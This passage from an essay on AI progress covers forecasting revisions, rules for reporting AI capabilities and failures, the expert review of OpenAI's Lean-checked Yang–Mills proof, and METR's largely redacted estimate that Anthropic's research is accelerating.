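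The group then returned to earlier dates. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only a slight further change.

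The November change was much larger. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) started from METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration due to AI. They calculated that AI alone was multiplying the pace by about 1.7, close to 80 percent of a doubling if the effects multiply (2⁰·⁸ ≈ 1.74). Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 percent chance that AI would speed up progress this much by November.

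Kokotajlo and his fellow forecasters now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They define this as AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only a 50 percent chance of reaching that point before 2029. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Their methods gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, and they published quickly, warning that the modelling might contain errors.

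Others changed their forecasts less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the new dates are a change in the right direction, but he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent and worries that some people are overreacting. He also points out that people are forecasting different events. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, while Christiano spoke of a possible AI takeover within six to 12 months. Someone could accept any one of these forecasts and reject the others.

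None of these forecasts can be scored yet, and some will be hard to score even later. Croxton (2026) reported the revisions in *‘I was seriously wrong’* under a headline that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year", and nothing that happens next year could make "may" false. If 2027 passes without a superhuman researcher, people will argue about whether some pause was big enough to meet the condition about a deliberate slowdown. Outsiders also can't observe which researchers a company would rather rely on.

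The group's reversals don't discredit it, since a forecaster should respond to new evidence. But after five versions in two years, one will probably look good whatever happens, so a fair grader has to score them all. The group's record may also be a poor guide to what comes next, because whether anyone slows AI down in 2027 is a political question. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, revisits a scenario that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 about the years to 2026, and finds that its technical forecasts mostly held up while its political, geopolitical and cultural ones mostly didn't.

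Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI", which it often describes as a country of geniuses in a data center, by early 2027. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, published by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, put the chance at about 6 percent. If no such system appears by then, that estimate's Brier score will be 0.004, which is almost perfect, and if one does, it will be 0.88.

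## Methods of reporting AI capabilities carefully

Enthusiasts or critics may quote a test result the day it is published, so one precaution is to put its limits in the same sentence as the number. METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) does this when it restates the earlier finding of a 20 percent slowdown, noting that the programmers were experienced open-source developers and that the data ran from February to June 2025. But METR's original paper had also stated its limits, and people repeated the figure without them.

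### Bowman's rule for reporting a failure

Bowman proposed that anyone describing a model's failure on a test should make clear what kind of model failed, whether it is significantly less capable than the current best, and whether the test was built to trick that model or one like it. Bowman based this rule of thumb on the "Bender Rule", which asks language researchers to name the languages they study.

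In September 2026, physics looked like one of the last subjects in which the best models did badly. *Is Physics Dead?* (Sous, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32 percent on CritPt, a benchmark of research-level problems, and 47 percent on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge.

Someone following Bowman's rule would name GPT-5.6 Sol and add that it was close to the best model available, since the newer GPT-6 Astra did no better on CritPt. They would also explain that Humanity's Last Exam screened its questions against leading models and dropped those the models could answer. The result would still read as an honest report of a weakness in the best systems.

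Physicists at Yale audited the leading physics benchmarks and found them broken, which made the reported scores misleading. After experts regraded the answers, the models' scores were close to the highest achievable.

Bowman's rule doesn't require checking whether a test's official answers are right. This check matters most for tests made of questions that models got wrong, because selecting those questions also selects mistakes in the answer key. Suppose experts write 1,000 questions and give the wrong official answer to 50 of them. A model that can solve 80 percent of the 950 sound questions fails 190, and it also fails the other 50 unless it makes the same mistakes as the experts. If the makers keep only the 240 questions the model failed, 21 percent of the test's official answers are wrong, and a perfect model would score 79 percent.

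Apple's unsolvable river-crossing puzzles would also have satisfied Bowman's rule. Asking whether anyone has checked that a perfect model could pass the test would catch both problems.

Reports of AI failures should also include a date. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes a benchmark of unpublished problems that the physicist Suvrat Raju collected from colleagues. In September, the leading models solved about 60 percent of them in preliminary results. By the time the team had finished the full set, GPT-6 Astra could solve nearly 90 percent.

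Nobody seems to have tested whether papers that follow Bowman's rule give readers more accurate beliefs. The rule hasn't become standard practice, since more than half of the abstracts that Gringras and Salahshoor studied still drew conclusions about AI in general.

### A matching rule for a success

Bowman deliberately wrote no matching rule for successes, because an old success misleads less than an old failure. That is a good argument about how long a true report stays true. But many exaggerated claims were misleading on the day they appeared. A rule for successes could ask the writer to make clear:

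- which system succeeded, in how many attempts, and with how much help from people or other software
- what the writer is comparing it with, and whether an older model or an ordinary program would have done as well
- whether the system could have found the answer in its training data or by searching
- whether the result that somebody checked is the result in the headline

A careful report of an AI capability describes the conditions behind the result. OpenAI did not meet this standard when it gave GPT-4's percentile on the bar exam without naming the comparison group. Kevin Weil's post about ten Erdős problems also fell short because it didn't mention that GPT-5 had looked up the solutions. The AI Security Institute's report on Mythos Preview easily meets the standard, since it gave the number of attempts and explained that the simulated network had no defenders.

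Claims about a company's own staff need more supporting detail because outsiders can't repeat the measurements. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* lists what Anthropic should publish with a staff productivity survey, including the question, how long people spent answering it, and whether the company considers the survey informative. Redwood also wants the company to define precisely the speed-up it believes occurred and explain why it believes this, even if it has to withhold some of the evidence.

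### The Yang–Mills review

The last question on the list, whether the checked result is the one in the headline, was central to judging the importance of a famous proof in autumn 2026. Yang–Mills theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. Jaffe and Witten's *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory* sets out the Millennium problem, which requires a proof that the quantum version of the theory is well defined in four dimensions and that its lightest particle has a mass above zero (the "mass gap"). In October, OpenAI announced a computer-checked proof of the first part, that the theory exists, but the mass gap remained open.

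OpenAI claimed to have proved the existence of quantum Yang-Mills theory and, without being asked, took the claim to five physicists. David Gross, who shared a Nobel prize for work on the strong force, chaired the group, and Arthur Jaffe had co-written the official description of the problem. By then a computer had checked every step of the proof. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explained in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were checking whether the definitions and the statement of the problem were standard, and whether the formal proof matched the written one.

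Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about learning the Lean language, gives an example of why people need to check that a formal statement means what was intended. Someone could write in Lean that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. This looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but natural numbers in Lean include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. It still compiles, because Lean would reject only an attempted proof of it.

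A statement that is too weak is more dangerous than a false one, because trying to prove a false statement exposes it, whereas a proof of a weak one can pass every check and establish less than its title implies. Douglas and colleagues reported on November 25 that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered was "a bit too weak" to show that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them. The announcement was therefore right, but the original evidence for it was insufficient, and no amount of further computer checking would have revealed that.

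The committee also found that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier human work on which the construction rests. A program can check whether each step of a proof follows from the last, but not who thought of it. After the Navier–Stokes announcement, the mathematician Olga Holtz had written in a post that a Lean check "cannot, by itself, settle scientific credit" or show that the process of discovery was fair (quoted in Torres 2026, *No. 025*). An expert committee can compare a proof with the published literature, but not with a company's private training records.

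Acceptance also covered only part of what OpenAI had claimed. The *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group*, from KITP, the physics institute where Gross works, describes a wider result about the full theory of the strong force and possible completions of the Standard Model of particle physics. Yang–Mills was one part of that result. By November 25 the committee had assessed only OpenAI's first submission.

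Experts can't examine everything this closely. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*, reported other results from the same announcement, in which Xena counts 722 mathematics papers. Of the 290 results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper's claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, came with Lean code that proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who took "comes with Lean code" to mean "a computer has checked the main result" would be wrong about 13 percent of the time.

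Even when the code states the right theorem, confirming this can take a lot of work. The AI company Axiom recently produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. The statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The blogger at Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem with them, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

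The committee's method also had a drawback, since keeping the Yang–Mills proof private during the check left everyone else arguing about a proof they couldn't read. The committee announced the proof's release on November 9, after what Lausson (2026), in *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI*, described as weeks of frustration among mathematicians. The committee argued that a short, fixed delay lets people publish a proof together with an account of what it does and doesn't establish.

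On November 25 the committee ended the delays, reasoning that the group applying such a policy shouldn't also set it. It published the rest of OpenAI's material at once, marked each item as unassessed and listed the problems it knew about. The labels serve much of the same purpose as the delays, as long as people who share the results include the labels.

### Evidence that outsiders can't see

METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic is improving its models is harder to check than the Yang–Mills proof, which anyone could eventually read, because most of the key evidence is still secret. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff inside the company from mid-August to late October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff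 numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

METR's estimate of a doubled rate applies to well-specified tasks and compares the present with March 2024 to October 2025. Part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's combined index. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, it got 1.4. METR said this number might be lower because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

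METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a note that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Their agreement let Anthropic remove any non-public information, and let METR disclose that information had been removed and whether the findings depended on it. Anthropic said it redacted confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

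Fear of a race between AI companies is a plausible reason for the redactions, since competitors would want details of how a company speeds up its research. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's business, and readers can't tell which purpose a particular one served. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers can at least see roughly what is missing. Publishing everything might not have settled the matter, because METR thought that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

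Readers therefore have to decide how far to trust METR, and its record helps. In May, METR (2026) had concluded that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because of a staff survey with a small sample and poor framing. The report also relied heavily on non-public evidence, and METR acknowledged in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it had not examined whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate. A group that was only lending its name to the company would be unlikely to have published such a review.

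The assessment also found an understated claim. Anthropic's public risk report in August acknowledged that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but by less than "a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public sentence was accurate, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from July's models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A company may want investors to hear that its research is speeding up and still have reason to play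 this down in a risk report.

The doubled rate spread quickly. A one-line summary of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story, described Anthropic as developing its systems "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier and did not mention well-specified tasks. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that the assessment had persuaded many people to expect faster progress. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) He regretted the redactions and said the estimates could be wrong.

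The AI Futures Project's figure of 1.7 for AI's own effect on the pace of progress starts from that doubled rate, but METR had said that it would not be surprised by a true rate nearer 1.3 or 3 times the old one. If AI is responsible for 80 percent of the acceleration, the same calculation gives 1.2 (1.3⁰·⁸) for the lower rate and 2.4 (3⁰·⁸) for the higher. Most of the evidence that might narrow this range is not public. As Brinsa puts it, the public got "the verdict without the evidence". People who distrust AI companies can therefore reject the verdict while people who expect superintelligence soon accept it, and neither group can show the other to be wrong. A second outside group with the same access could test METR's interpretation without giving anything to competitors.

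### Responsible scepticism

The same care applies to judging the debate as a whole. Williams offers sceptics a standard in response to what he calls the superintelligence perspective. People who hold it expect AI to do most of the work of building better AI within a few years. They expect this to lead quickly to systems far more capable than the best humans at virtually every mental task, which they think will transform the world soon afterwards. Williams points out that each prediction combines a direction with a speed and scale.

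In Williams's account, a responsible sceptic doubts the speed and scale of change from AI. Such a sceptic doesn't deny what AI can already do or is clearly on track to do, confidently predict that current methods are about to stop working, or assume that human abilities depend on something no machine could reproduce. Williams counts the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan among those who meet this standard.

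Williams thinks sceptics of this kind must allow that the enthusiasts may be right, and that this possibility should weigh heavily on collective decisions. He also thinks it very important that the two sides agree about direction. A sceptic may expect in 2045 what an enthusiast expects in 2028, but a government that believed the sceptic would still have to prepare.

The standard is useful because a critic can clearly fail it, for instance by describing current models as fancy autocomplete. Its weak point is the phrase "clearly on track", because the two sides often disagree about what AI is on track to do. At the end of 2024, the typical AI researcher expected AI to take decades to solve a famous open maths problem. That turned out to be a bad forecast, but not an irresponsible one. An enthusiast could call such a researcher "irresponsible" to avoid answering them, as people have done with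 the words "criti-hype" and "denialism". The standard would be fairer if a matching one required enthusiasts to avoid claiming abilities that systems lack, give dates for their predictions, and allow that progress may be slower than they expect.

### Public knowledge or political opposition

People who think hype does harm disagree about what to do. Most respondents to the AAAI survey supported educating the public and fact-checking claims about AI. Chowdhary, Zhang and Green think this leaves the industry's power intact, and want people to organize against the industry instead. Bowman's warning about losing people's trust applies to both teachers and campaigners who exaggerate the weaknesses of AI.

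People can oppose AI companies without denying that their systems work. The Fields medallists' declaration of September 2026 protests against the companies. According to Torres, the signatories object to an approach driven by benchmarks, which they consider badly out of line with the goals of mathematics. That objection would stand even if every result the companies announced was correct.

Researchers have hardly tested any of these remedies. The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi measured how alarming headlines affect readers but didn't test a correction or a lesson about how AI works, so support for teaching the public rests on opinion. The evidence for public correction is better, though it consists of single cases. OpenAI deleted its Erdős post within days of Thomas Bloom's reply, and Apple's team dropped the impossible puzzles after Lawsen and others pointed them out. The evidence for outside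 checking is similar, and its clearest success was catching the weak Yang–Mills theorem. Careful wording has the worst record, since people misquoted METR's productivity studies in both directions. Political campaigns have won temporary halts to data center construction in several places, but nobody has measured whether they changed what officials or the public believe about AI.

Some of this could be tested cheaply. A university could randomly send journalists one of two versions of the same announcement, one giving the model, date and conditions in the first sentence and the other giving them at the end. Comparing how many of the resulting articles kept those details would show whether placement matters. Corrections could be tested in the same way, by comparing what readers believe a week after seeing a false claim with or without a correction. Researchers can't randomly assign political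 campaigns to cities, but they could survey officials before and after a campaign and compare them with officials in similar cities that had none.
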